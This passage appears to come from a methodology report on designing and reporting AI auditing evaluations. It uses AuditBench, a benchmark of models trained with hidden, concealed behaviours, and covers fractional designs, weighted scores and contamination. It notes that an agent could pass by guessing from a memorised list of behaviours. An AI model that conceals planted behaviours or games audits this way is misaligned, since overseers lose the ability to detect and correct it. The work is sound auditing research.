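Researchers can also leave some cells empty on purpose. With seven methods and seven cases, they can try each method on three cases so that every pair of methods shares exactly one case. This takes 21 cells instead of 49 but makes the standard error of a difference between two methods about 73% larger. Trying all seven methods on the same three cases also takes 21 cells and increases the standard error by only 53%. The sparse design therefore makes sense mainly when a case can't be used with every method, for example because programmers remember the faults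 in a program they have already seen, or when researchers want to look for failures over a wider range of cases.

*Fractional designs* are more useful for building the cases. *AuditBench*, for example, could have used only two of its four combinations of training and concealment for each behaviour. Half the behaviours would have had transcripts with SFT and documents with KTO, and the other half transcripts with KTO and documents with SFT. This would have cut the number of models from 56 to 28 and the number of runs from 11,648 to 5,824, while still testing every behaviour with both training methods and both kinds of concealment.

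A fractional design makes some effects impossible to separate. If a tool did especially badly on transcript models with KTO, the cause could be that combination or the seven behaviours planted in those models. In *AuditBench*, the tools' leads depended heavily on the combination, so a fractional design would have obscured one of its main findings. Such a design is a better choice when earlier experiments suggest that these interactions are small.

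### When the decision needs one number

A manager choosing an auditing tool can't act on a table of 728 success rates. The evaluator can give a single number instead, provided it fits the decision. If a company always trains its models the same way, the best number is a tool's lead over the alternatives on test cases trained that way. When an attacker can choose how to attack a defence, the best number is the defence's worst result across the possible attacks.

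For a mixture of models, one method's expected lead over another is the average of its leads on each kind of model, weighted by how common that kind is. In *AuditBench*, which counts its four groups of models equally, scaffolded text completion leads the default agent by 22.5 points. If nine in ten of a developer's models resembled the hardest group and the rest the easiest, the expected lead would be at most about 6.5 points. The weights are often guesses, and results with different weights can't be compared between reports, so the evaluator should also publish the unweighted results.

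A single score also can't show whether failures are predictable. NIST found that a set of language models scored about 83% on each of two tasks, one with simple tables and one with logical arguments. Compared with the logic task, the models' results on the table task varied less between attempts at the same question and more between different questions. Users could therefore learn which questions to check more easily on the table task.

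### When published cases become training data

Once test cases are public, they may end up in the training data of later models. The 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* are public, and the investigator has ten guesses. An agent that had memorised the list could submit ten of the behaviours at random and be right 71% of the time without asking the target anything, while the best auditing tool scored 58%.

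Holding back some cases protects against this. ISED suggests comparing scores on the published and unpublished parts of a benchmark to detect contamination, but says the risk will fall substantially only if a large share is withheld. Otherwise, developers can generate training data that resembles the published part. NIST has started an evaluation programme with blind test data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST cautioned against reading too much into early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

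Keeping some cases secret splits a small safety benchmark into sets too small for precise estimates. If seven of 14 behaviours stay secret, the 95% interval for a method's average lead on them is plus or minus 18 points, under the usual assumption about the spread. Comparing the two halves would reliably reveal only a very large advantage on the published cases, since even a 20-point gap could be due to chance.

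Evaluators can withhold the contents of a test case and still publish its scores, using a code instead of its name and describing its type in general terms. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, proposes a similar division for biological risks. Evaluators would publish the main findings and the study's limitations, share detailed methods with trusted networks, and withhold private datasets.

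However, outsiders then can't check the cases. The smaller *AuditBench* models had to be public for researchers to test whether they showed their documented behaviours. Evaluators could allow this kind of check by publishing each set of cases after replacing it with a new one, but the check would come late and they would have to keep building new cases.
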